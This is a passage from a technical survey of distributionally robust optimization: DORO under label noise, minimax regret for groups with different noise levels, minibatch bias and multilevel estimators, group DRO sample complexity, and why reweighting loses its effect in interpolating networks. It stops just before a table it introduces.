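The results are clearest on CelebA, where CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by 12.2. CVaR-DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered average accuracy by only 2.1. On CivilComments, CVaR DRO did not beat ERM on either measure. CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy was 3.4 points higher than ERM's, but the 95% confidence intervals, of about two points either way, overlap.

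DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than the corresponding form of DRO in all six comparisons. But for chi-square DRO on CelebA, the gain was only half a point, well within the uncertainty, and average accuracy fell.

The best values of α don't match the theory, because they are far larger than the smallest group's share of the data. On CelebA, where that share is 0.0085, CVaR DRO did best at α = 0.1 and CVaR-DORO at α = 0.2. On CivilComments, where it is 0.0037, both did best at α = 0.1. The CVaR guarantee does not cover the smallest groups at these levels, so any gains on them must have come from what they share with other hard examples.

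In a separate comparison of ε values on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at 0.005, so Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the data are noise. But the best ε also depends on how many rare, correctly labelled examples DORO discards, so it is a poor estimate of the noise rate.

A more serious qualification is that the researchers used group labels on validation data to choose α, ε and which checkpoint to keep, although none of the methods used them for training. The choice of checkpoint matters because worst-group accuracy fluctuated so much during training. On CelebA, its standard deviation across epochs was 8.6 points for ERM, 21.5 for CVaR DRO and 16.8 for CVaR-DORO.

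When Zhai and colleagues instead kept the CelebA model with the highest average validation accuracy, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 72.2% to 45.4%, just below ERM's 45.8%. Chi-square DRO fell to 20.7%. ERM had the highest worst-group accuracy under the two other rules they tried that need no group labels, so someone without group labels would have done better with ERM in this experiment.

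### Evidence beyond the loss

Following each example through training can give more information. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) flags examples whose given label keeps receiving a low probability. On WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 common-sense questions, it flagged only 31 examples. Human annotators judged 67% of these to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the others. The flags are useful to somebody who will check the examples by hand, but discarding the flagged examples automatically would have lost some sound ones.

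Researchers also disagree about which signal separates mislabelled examples from hard or unusual ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that a model's predictions persistently contradict wrong labels, while hard but correctly labelled images show a mixed pattern. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that wrong labels produce erratic losses and minority examples produce consistently high ones. As evidence, it reports that giving more weight to high-loss examples still beat random reweighting with 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 corrupted. But CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so this test does not show whether the losses of a neglected minority differ from those of mislabelled examples.

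Methods for detecting wrong labels can repeat the original problem by treating rare examples as suspect. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), detectors tended to give low trust scores to examples from minority classes. Calibrating the model first, so that its predicted probabilities better matched how often it was right, removed this tendency on the paper's benchmark.

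A small, carefully labelled sample provides stronger evidence. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) chooses training weights by their effect on performance on a clean set with group labels. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were wrong. Mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, while most correctly labelled ones received more weight than majority examples, a distinction that DORO cannot make.

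The method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also needs such a sample, but it chooses weights by comparing images rather than by using the loss. A training image gets more weight the more it resembles clean validation images with the same label, most of which come from minority groups. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird should look unlike the correctly labelled waterbirds and so receive little weight. The method outperformed earlier ones under label noise, including noise concentrated in the minority groups.

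Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that DORO's guarantees concern the exact minimum of its objective, which its training algorithm may not find. They give an efficient algorithm with a proven error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, even if an opponent inspects the data and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it. The result covers linear predictors with certain convex losses, and shifts measured by Wasserstein distance. For these problems, the DRO objective equals the average loss plus a penalty on parameter size. It therefore gives no extra weight to a neglected sub-population, so the algorithm does not solve the problem that DORO addresses.

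Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend the idea to models that predict the time until an event. A common loss for these models compares each patient who has the event with everyone still at risk at that time, so the method can't simply sort separate losses and discard the highest. Their algorithm alternates between updating weights that reduce the influence of suspected outliers and weights that emphasise the worst-served patients. For losses calculated separately for each example, the formulation includes CVaR-DORO as a special case. In tests on simulated data and two medical data sets, the algorithm trained more stably than chi-square DRO on contaminated data and substantially improved worst-group performance.

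### Groups with different noise levels

Unpredictable outcomes are also a problem for group DRO. In an earlier example, a model estimated a single number θ with squared loss, where every value was 0 in group A and 2 in group B. Suppose the values in B now scatter around 2 with variance v. The best estimate for B is still 2, but the loss on B rises by v whatever the model does. Group DRO equalises the two losses if it can, which gives θ = 1 + v/4 until θ reaches 2.

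| Variance in B | Group DRO's θ | Weight on B | Loss on A | Loss on B | Avoidable loss on A | Avoidable loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 100% | 4.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

At a variance of 4 or more, group DRO gives no weight to group A in order to fit a group whose loss it cannot reduce any further. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) reports the same effect in simulations, where group DRO's estimate moved towards the groups with the highest unavoidable loss as the noise grew.

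The correction is to compare groups by excess loss, the loss minus the lowest loss achievable on the same group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call it regret, and propose to minimise its largest value. For named groups this minimax regret problem is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big\{ L_g(\theta) - L_g^* \big\}, \qquad L_g^* = \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')$$

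In the example, $L_A^* = 0$ and $L_B^* = v$. The variance cancels, so θ = 1 at every noise level. This is the calibrated version of group DRO that Słowik and colleagues recommend. Oren and colleagues make a similar correction for language models, because some topics are harder to predict than others.

Agarwal and Zhang also show that excess loss can be easier to learn from. For squared loss and a convex set of models, the part of their bound due to limited data shrinks as $1/n$, whereas the worst-case loss that DRO minimises can converge no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$ under the same conditions.

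Agarwal and Zhang give another example to show that minimax regret does not always choose the better model. One model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The lowest achievable losses on the two groups are 0 and 0.40, so the largest excess loss is 0.50 for the first model and 0.51 for the second. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model, although its loss is only 0.01 lower on the first group and is 0.50 higher on the second. Group DRO selects the second model, which most people would prefer.

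A low excess loss can also hide a problem that better data would solve. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) group patients by which medical tests they have had. They prove that additional tests cannot raise the lowest achievable loss if the patients are otherwise alike and the model can ignore the extra results. Patients with few tests may therefore have a low excess loss and still receive poor predictions.

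Using excess loss instead of loss makes almost no difference when every example in a group has the same label. A model that always predicts that label has almost zero loss on the group, so the group's excess loss is essentially its loss. This applies to the usual groups in Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, which all combine the label with an attribute. Using excess loss matters for groups with mixed outcomes, such as a hospital's patients.

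Excess loss removes noise only if the adversary cannot select examples by their outcome, so it does not work for DRO over arbitrary sub-populations. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient a 5% risk of a complication, and the adversary selects the patients who had one. Another model that always predicts a complication has almost no loss on these patients, so the first model's excess loss on them is almost as high as its loss.

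### Estimating the lowest achievable loss

Nobody knows $L_g^*$ in advance, and both obvious estimates are biased. A model trained on the group alone may memorise its training examples, which makes its training loss too low. Its loss on new examples is too high if the group was too small to learn from. An estimate that is too high understates the group's excess loss and so reduces its weight, which is most likely to happen to small groups. Only differences between the groups' estimation errors matter, since adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the best model unchanged.

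Statisticians have studied a related quantity, the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. The mean squared error of one estimator in *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) shrinks as $N^{-2\gamma/(\gamma+d)}$, where N is the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions and γ a measure of smoothness. With γ = 1 and ten dimensions, halving the estimator's typical error takes about 2,000 times as much data. Estimating the Bayes error would be easier if each example came with the probability of each label, but *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) notes that earlier estimators had only one definite label per example.

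Konti and colleagues use nested cross-validation. For each group, they hold out part of the training data, choose and train a model on the rest, and measure its loss on the held-out part. They choose the type of model by splitting the rest again, because choosing and evaluating it on the same patients would make the estimated loss too low. They repeat this for every part, average the losses, and subtract a margin for uncertainty to avoid hiding a group's excess loss.

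The comparison of objectives covers three medical data sets and simulated data for which the lowest achievable losses can be calculated. The table gives the largest excess loss of any group for models that differ only in the objective. In the simulations, every group has the same kind of patients but different tests.

| Data | ERM | Group DRO | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, 17,005 adults in a US health survey | 0.328 | 0.275 | 0.264 |
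| EMBED, 128,680 breast-exam records | 2.587 | 0.177 | 0.165 |
| Fed-Heart, 920 patients in four hospitals | 0.230 | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| Simulation, groups of 4,000 to 100 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.387 |
| Simulation, groups of 20,000 to 30 | 0.929 | 0.672 | 0.653 |

In the first simulation, the largest group had only very noisy tests, so its loss could hardly be reduced. Group DRO still weighted it heavily and left the rarest group with an excess loss of 0.51, compared with 0.39 under minimax regret. With the more extreme group sizes, the rarest group also had the highest loss, so both objectives gave it more weight and the results were similar. The differences on NHANES and EMBED are small, and Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for them.

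On Fed-Heart, the estimates for the smallest hospitals were unreliable. For the 123 Swiss patients, the margin lowered the estimate from 0.238 to 0.076. Minimax regret had a higher excess loss there than group DRO, but that measurement used the same unreliable estimates. Minimax regret's largest ordinary loss was 0.558, lower than group DRO's 0.589, so each method did better on the objective the other was trained for.

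## Training on large data sets

In CVaR DRO and chi-square DRO, the adversary's weights depend on the losses of all N training examples. Computing the weights exactly requires running the model on the whole data set before every update, which is slow for a data set such as ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs.

ERM avoids this problem because the average gradient over a small random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the data, so its errors cancel out over many steps. For convex losses, ERM needs on the order of 1/ε² gradients to come within ε of the lowest possible loss, however large the data set. Levy and colleagues set out to make the number of gradients DRO needs independent of N as well.

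The obvious shortcut is to let the adversary reweight only the n examples in a batch. For CVaR DRO at α = 0.1 with a batch of 100, this means averaging the gradients of the ten examples with the highest losses.

### Why a small batch understates the worst case

The worst examples in a batch are not always among the worst in the data. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, the true objective is the average of the losses between 0.9 and 1, which is 0.95. In a batch of 10, the adversary puts all the weight on the highest loss, which averages 10/11 ≈ 0.909. In a batch of 100, the ten highest losses have an expected average of 0.946.

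The shortcut also changes which examples influence the model. In the true objective, an example in the worst tenth has a weight of 10 and every other example has a weight of 0. In a batch of 10, an example counts only if its loss is higher than the other nine. If its loss exceeds a share u of all losses, its average weight is therefore $10u^9$. This weight rises gradually with loss instead of jumping from 0 to 10, reaching 1.3 at the 80th percentile, 3.9 at the 90th and 6.3 at the 95th. About 35% of the weight falls on examples outside the worst tenth, compared with 12% for batches of 100.

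The bias is always downward. In the threshold form of CVaR, if every batch used the best threshold η for the full data, the batch values would average to the true objective. Instead, each batch uses the threshold that minimises its own value, which can only lower that value. The same argument applies to chi-square DRO.

Training on small batches therefore optimises a milder objective than the one the user chose. With a batch of one, the adversary has only one example to weight, so the method is ERM. In the example with evenly spread losses, the CVaR of a batch of 10 at α = 0.1 has the same average value as the true CVaR at α = 0.18.

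### How quickly the bias and the noise shrink

For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that

$$0 \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[\text{batch value}] \;\le\; B \min\Big\{1, \frac{3}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}\Big\}$$

At α = 0.1 the bound is uninformative for batches of 90 or fewer examples. It covers even the hardest kind of data, in which the losses take only two values. The table compares such a case, where a tenth of the examples have a loss of 1 and the rest 0, with evenly spread losses.

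| Batch size | Average batch value, evenly spread losses | Average batch value, losses of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.946 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.9496 | 0.962 |
| True objective | 0.95 | 1 |

When losses are 0 or 1, a batch with too few bad examples fills out its worst tenth with zeros, which lowers the average over that tenth, while extra bad examples in other batches don't raise it. The resulting bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $1/n$ when losses are evenly spread. Levy and colleagues show that the faster rate holds whenever the distribution of losses has no gaps, and that for CVaR it is enough to have no gap near the threshold.

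For chi-square DRO with radius ρ, their bound on the bias is proportional to $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n / n}$. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) applies the CVaR bound to learning decision rules and modifies the chi-square argument to obtain a bound without the logarithm.

A third objective turns out to be easier to optimise than chi-square DRO with a fixed radius. It lets the adversary choose any weights but charges for the divergence at a price λ:

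$$\max_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i \ell_i - \lambda D_{\chi^2}(q) \Big\}$$

A smaller penalty coefficient λ allows more extreme weights. For the ten losses used earlier (0.1 five times, 0.2, 0.3, 1, 2 and 6), λ = 1 makes the adversary's probabilities proportional to the losses, so the loss of 6 receives 60% of the probability. At λ = 0.4 it receives all of it. The bias for this penalised objective is at most proportional to $B^2/(\lambda n)$, even if the losses take only two values.

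Batch gradients are also noisy. If no example's gradient is longer than G, the variance for CVaR is at most proportional to $G^2/(\alpha n)$, as expected when only αn examples in the batch have any weight. The variance for the penalised objective also falls as 1/n. There is no such guarantee with a fixed chi-square radius, because for every batch size Levy and colleagues construct a problem in which the variance is still of order ρ.

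In the worst case, the batch method for CVaR needs batches of about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ examples to make the bias small enough, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, for a total of about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^4)$ gradients. If the losses are smooth and have no gap near the threshold, an accelerated gradient method reduces the total to about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$.

### The bias of a large batch at the price of a small one

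To reach the lower cost without those assumptions, Levy and colleagues adapt multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that estimates an expensive quantity as a cheap one plus a series of corrections. Each update begins with a small batch size $n_0$ and then follows four steps:

1. Draw a number J that is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a maximum, which takes the remaining probability.
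2. Draw a batch of $2^J n_0$ examples.
3. Compute the DRO gradient on the whole batch and on each half separately. The correction is the gradient on the whole batch minus the average of the other two.
4. Divide the correction by the probability of the J that came up, and add it to the DRO gradient on the first $n_0$ examples.

The correction estimates how much the gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing it by the probability of drawing that batch size compensates for how rarely the size comes up, so the average over many draws is the sum of the corrections for all sizes.

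The objective's value shows the same effect as its gradient. With evenly spread losses and $n_0 = 10$, the starting value averages 0.909. The corrections average 0.0195 from 10 to 20 examples, 0.0105 from 20 to 40, and 0.0054 from 40 to 80. If the maximum J is 10, the corrections continue up to a batch of 10,240, where the remaining bias is 0.00004, but the method draws only 110 examples per update on average.

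The drawback is the variance, because in this example the largest batch comes up once in 512 updates and its correction is then multiplied by 512. For CVaR and the penalised objective, Levy and colleagues prove that the average squared correction shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size. So when the probability of a batch halves with each doubling of its size, the variance and the average number of gradients per update both grow only with the logarithm of the largest batch size. CVaR needs about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradients in total, ignoring logarithmic factors.

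This approach fails for chi-square DRO with a fixed radius, because the variance of the corrections has no suitable bound. Levy and colleagues instead use the fact that

$$\text{chi-square objective at radius } \rho \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big\{ \text{penalised objective at price } \lambda + \lambda\rho \big\}$$

and train the model and the price together. Very low prices cause trouble because they make the gradients noisy. It is safe to ignore prices below ε/(2ρ), since this raises the minimum by at most ε/2, and the best price is never above B/ρ. But searching this whole range at once costs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$, more than the plain batch method.

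Levy and colleagues use a doubling scheme, which divides the range of λ into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, trains a model on each, and keeps the model with the lowest estimated objective. For B = 1, ρ = 4.5 and ε = 0.01, λ runs from 0.0011 to 0.22, so eight intervals cover the range. Within an interval, the step sizes no longer have to suit both very small and very large values of λ, and the total computation falls to about $\rho/\varepsilon^3$. In practice, they suggest tuning λ directly on validation data, as users rarely know which ρ they want.

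### What a given accuracy costs

For convex losses, the table gives the number of gradients needed to come within ε of the best objective value, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. N is the number of training examples and d is the number of parameters.

| Method | CVaR DRO | Chi-square DRO, fixed radius | Chi-square penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data at every step | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
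| Stochastic gradients on the threshold form | 1/(α²ε²) | no guarantee | 1/(λ²ε²) |
| Full-data training on a sufficiently large subsample | | ρ²d/ε⁴ | |
| Learning one weight per example | N/ε² | ρN/ε² | |
| Levy and colleagues | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε³ | 1/(λε²) |
| Lower bound for any method that sees random examples | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

The threshold form gives unbiased gradients even from single examples, but batches are still useful because its steps can become very noisy. It multiplies the gradient of any example with a loss above η by 1/α, and if η is too low at some point in training, this happens to most examples. The bound on the computation required therefore grows with 1/α², so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100, compared with 10 for the multilevel method.

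The lower bound for CVaR comes from a problem in which a bad outcome has probability slightly above or slightly below α. If the probability is α + δ, the worst fraction α of outcomes are all bad, and the learner should avoid the risk. If it is α − δ, the learner should take as much risk as possible. Telling the two cases apart takes about α/δ² examples, and the wrong choice is worse than the right one by about δ/α. Setting this difference equal to ε gives δ = αε, so the learner needs about 1/(αε²) examples.

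No method that works from random examples can improve much on the multilevel method for CVaR or the penalised objective. For chi-square DRO with a fixed radius, Levy and colleagues leave open whether the number of gradient evaluations needed is closer to ρ/ε² or to their bound of ρ/ε³.

### Digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet and on the mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits that Duchi and Namkoong had used. On both, they trained only a linear classifier on features from an existing neural network, so the losses were convex. The next table shows how many epochs each method took to come within 2% of the lowest objective value found. One epoch means computing as many gradients as there are training examples.

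| Data and objective | Batch of 50 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 5,000 | Full data | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CVaR, α = 0.02 | 189 | 115 | 193 | 1,035 | 9.0 times |
| Digits, chi-square, ρ = 1 | not reached | 74 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 times |
| Digits, penalty, λ = 0.05 | 107 | 104 | 131 | 1,680 | 16 times |
| ImageNet, CVaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 245 | 27 times |
| ImageNet, chi-square, ρ = 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 160 | 32 times |
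| ImageNet, penalty, λ = 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 180 | 36 times |

Full-batch training took 9 to 36 times as much work as training with the best batch size. For the penalised objective on ImageNet, it took 380 minutes instead of 16.5. Very small batches were also slow, because the computer could do less of the work in parallel. A batch of 10 needed only 7 epochs but took 850 minutes.

The multilevel method has the best guarantee but was slower in practice. For the penalised objective, it did not come within 2% of the optimum in the time allowed on either data set. The variance it added slowed it down, and removing the bias helped little here. Batches larger than 10 already led to nearly optimal models, except for chi-square DRO with a fixed radius on the digits.

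Levy and colleagues measured the bias directly and found that it was large for small batches, as their theory predicts, so a small bias does not explain this result. They suggest that the bias may be nearly the same for every model, in which case it would lower the objective without moving its minimum. This is a conjecture about linear classifiers on two data sets. On the digits, models trained with batches of 10 did behave more like ERM models on test data, as expected from a milder objective.

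Two older approaches did well under some conditions. Stochastic gradients on the threshold form matched the batch method at α = 0.02 but became much worse as α fell towards 0.0002. Methods that learn one weight per example were faster than the batch method on the digits but slower on ImageNet. Levy and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of training examples the model still got wrong, which was below 100 for the digits and above 100,000 for ImageNet.

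### What the cheaper training gained

On the digits, DRO reduced the log loss on the worst subgroup, which was usually typed 9s, by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM. The average log loss rose slightly, and average accuracy did not visibly change. On ImageNet, log loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy on them rose by about 4 points, but average log loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

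The gains appeared mainly in log loss, and worst-group accuracy on the digits improved only a little. Levy and colleagues relate this to Hu and colleagues' proof that, for the 0-1 loss, DRO ranks models in the same order as ERM. They conclude that DRO is most promising where the data contain distinct subgroups and users need reliable probabilities.

The guarantees do not explain these gains, because they cover only larger groups. With α at 0.02, the guarantee covers sub-populations with at least 2% of the data, but typed 9s make up about 0.1% of the digits and all typed digits about 1%. On ImageNet, α was 0.1, and ten classes make up about 1% of the data. A chi-square radius of 1 covers only sub-populations with at least a third of the data. As in earlier experiments, the rare groups seem to have benefited because they resembled other hard examples. Levy and colleagues also used subgroup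 results to choose α, ρ and λ, so the comparison does not show what somebody without group labels would have achieved.

Faster optimisation makes these objectives practical on large data sets but does not change which sub-populations they cover. A mislabelled photograph with a high loss receives the same weight whether the optimisation takes 16 minutes or six hours. If DRO performs badly after the training objective has converged, a faster algorithm will not improve the results.

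### How the cost grows with the number of groups

Group DRO avoids the downward bias because it updates its group weights gradually instead of choosing new ones for each batch. For fixed weights, sampling a group with probability proportional to its weight and then drawing one example from it gives an unbiased gradient. Training on whichever group has the highest average loss in the current batch would introduce an upward bias. For example, if two groups each have losses of 0 and 1 equally often, both have a true average loss of 0.5, but the higher of two draws, one from each group, averages 0.75.

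Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to need at most on the order of m²/ε² examples for m groups. Soma and colleagues reduce this bound to the order of m/ε² and prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Going from 4 groups to 16 multiplies the older bound by at least 16 and the newer one by at most 4.

The improvement comes from how the algorithm chooses groups. If it draws all groups equally often, an unbiased gradient for group g needs a factor of $m q_g$, which can be as large as m. Soma and colleagues draw groups in proportion to $q_g$, so the gradient needs no such factor. They then divide the loss by $q_g$ when updating the weights, to compensate for drawing low-weight groups less often. A second version of their algorithm replaces the exponential update with one that takes slightly more computation but removes a factor of log m.

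These rates can be roughly compared with those for CVaR DRO, in which 1/α takes the place of m. For ten groups of equal size and α = 0.1, both methods need computation of order 10/ε². The amounts differ when a group is small. Covering the 56 waterbirds on land with CVaR DRO requires 1/α to be about 86, whereas m is only 4 for group DRO.

Part of this advantage comes from the assumption behind the group DRO rates that the learner can draw a fresh example from any group on request. If new data arrive in their natural proportions, finding one waterbird on land takes about 86 photographs. The learner can avoid this search by drawing repeatedly from the 56 in the training set, but the guarantee then covers only the training loss, not the loss on new photographs.

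The lower bound of m/ε² describes the hardest problems, in which the groups' losses are almost equal. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider problems where, for every possible model, at most β groups have losses at least λ above all the others. Their algorithm first samples every group to identify those with the highest losses, then samples only those. The part of the number of samples that grows with 1/ε² then depends on β instead of m, apart from a logarithm. If β is 3 and there are 20 groups, that part could fall to less than a sixth. However, the initial sample in the basic version grows with the number of parameters. The gap must also exist for every model, while their experiments on practical data found it near the best model.

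Earlier algorithms take either one example per round or one from every group, which is awkward when, say, the number of available human reviewers changes from day to day. The algorithm in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) can take any number of examples r per round, from 1 to the number of groups m. It draws one example from a group chosen according to the current weights and the other r − 1 from different groups chosen at random, to check whether their losses have changed. For any fixed r, it needs about m log m/ε² examples in total, so taking four per round instead of one cuts the number of rounds by three quarters but does not reduce the amount of data needed.

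Other recent results limit what better algorithms could achieve. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study classifiers for k data sources with a limited amount of label noise. For a single source, the number of examples needed can grow as slowly as 1/ε. They prove that learning from several sources together requires on the order of k/ε² examples, even when the noise level is constant, unless the learner treats each source separately. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 100 times as large as 1/ε. The extra examples are needed to verify that a classifier is nearly optimal. Comparing the classifier with the lowest achievable error on each source, as minimax regret does for groups, multiplies the number of examples required by a further factor that depends on k.

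Even when the learner chooses which examples to label, the number of labels it needs still depends on the number of sources, k. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, proves that part of this number must grow in proportion to k if no available classifier is perfect and the learner has to pick one of them.

### Going back to the same examples

The lower bounds above apply to learners that receive only random draws. A training set is finite, so an algorithm can also store information about it and revisit particular examples.

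*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) gives an algorithm for both kinds of DRO. The algorithm computes all N losses at one setting of the parameters and then searches only a small ball around it. Inside the ball, no loss can change by much more than ε, so the stored losses still give a good estimate of the adversary's weights, and sampling a few examples at a time is enough. The algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ such balls. Its total computation is of order $N\varepsilon^{-2/3} + \varepsilon^{-2}$, whatever the number of groups or the size of the uncertainty set.

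This is a large improvement on using the full data at every step, but the simpler methods often need less computation. For 1.2 million examples and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, it improves on the m/ε² rate only with more than about 2,600 groups, and on the multilevel method for CVaR only when α is below about 0.0004 (fewer than 500 photographs). It is therefore most useful for objectives close to the maximum loss, which are also the most sensitive to mislabelled examples.

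*Drago* (2024) combines small batches with stored information that reduces the variance of the gradients. It converges linearly, meaning that each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same amount of computation. This guarantee does not cover non-convex losses.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) uses stored information more simply. With its penalty based on KL divergence, the adversary gives each example a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and β controls the strength of the adversary. At β = 1, an example with a loss of 2 is 6.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 0.1. The algorithm stores one number per example, its last known loss, and draws batches with probabilities computed from these losses, so it needs no extra pass through the data.

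The method avoids the bias of small batches but introduces a different error, because the stored losses are out of date. An example whose loss has risen since it was last drawn will be drawn too rarely. The method partly corrects this, because that example becomes more likely to be drawn whenever the losses of other examples fall. Fidon and colleagues also prove that, for wide enough neural networks and small enough steps, the basic version of the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the DRO objective is as small as desired. In their experiments on brain tumour scans, the method reduced the spread between the better and worse segmentations by 2% for two tumour regions.

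## Neural networks that fit every training example

A large neural network can often fit its training set almost perfectly, which researchers call interpolation. The loss is then near zero on every training example, so the adversary has no high-loss examples to upweight. The same model can nearly minimise the ERM, CVaR DRO and group DRO objectives, even if it does badly on new examples from a small group.

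### When every objective is near zero

Suppose that no loss is negative and that the average training loss is ε. CVaR DRO can multiply an example's weight by at most 1/α, and the losses in a group with a share $p_g$ of the data cannot add up to more than the total. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad L_g \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p_g}$$

If ε is 0.0001 on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land have an average loss of at most 0.0086, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct label. Training for the worst case can therefore reduce their loss very little.

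A group's test loss is its training loss plus a generalisation gap. When the training loss is near zero for every group, almost all the differences in test loss between groups come from the gap, which none of the three objectives measures.

Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this matters by taking networks already trained on other data, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and training them further with ERM or group DRO. Standard training lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI, and every model ended with at least 99% training accuracy on its worst group. The researchers then tried to prevent such a close fit in two ways. One was a much stronger L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the objective. The other was early stopping, after one epoch on the image data sets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracies.

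| Training | Benchmark | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
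| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO did not change worst-group accuracy under standard training. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.8%. The pattern was the same but smaller on MultiNLI, although stronger penalties did not help there.

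A network that cannot fit every training example has to get some of them wrong, and the objective determines which. With the strong penalty on CelebA, training accuracy on the worst group was 40.4% for ERM and 93.4% for group DRO. The penalty kept the generalisation gaps small, so test accuracies were similar to training accuracies.

Regularisation made ERM worse on the rare groups of both image data sets, so comparing group DRO with ERM at the same regularisation exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. Early-stopped group DRO beat the best ERM model in the table by 47 points on CelebA, 26 on Waterbirds and 12 on MultiNLI.

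Waterbirds is a partial exception. Under standard training, group DRO scored 16.9 points higher than ERM on the worst group, although both models classified every training image correctly. Many models can fit the same training set, and the group weights evidently influenced which one training found.

### Why the weights can lose their effect

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies any method that weights each training example, takes gradient steps on the weighted loss, and may update the weights between steps. This class includes ERM, fixed weights, CVaR DRO, chi-square DRO and group DRO.

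Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. No input may be a combination of the others. Each step is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i \big(\theta \cdot x_i - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

where $q_i$ is the current weight on example i. A step only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but exactly one combination of the inputs, added to the starting parameters, fits every label. Any method in the class whose training loss falls to zero must therefore arrive at the same model.

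An invented data set shows what this model can look like. It has 100 examples with labels of 1 or −1, and the inputs contain three kinds of features:

- The background feature is 3 or −3. Its sign matches the label in 95 majority examples and is the opposite in 5 minority examples.
- The bird feature is 1 or −1 and always matches the label.
- Each example also has a private feature, which is 10 for that example and 0 for all others, so the model can memorise it.

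Training starts with all parameters at zero. The table gives the model's output on new examples, multiplied by the correct label, so a positive number means a correct prediction. All 100 private features are zero in new examples.

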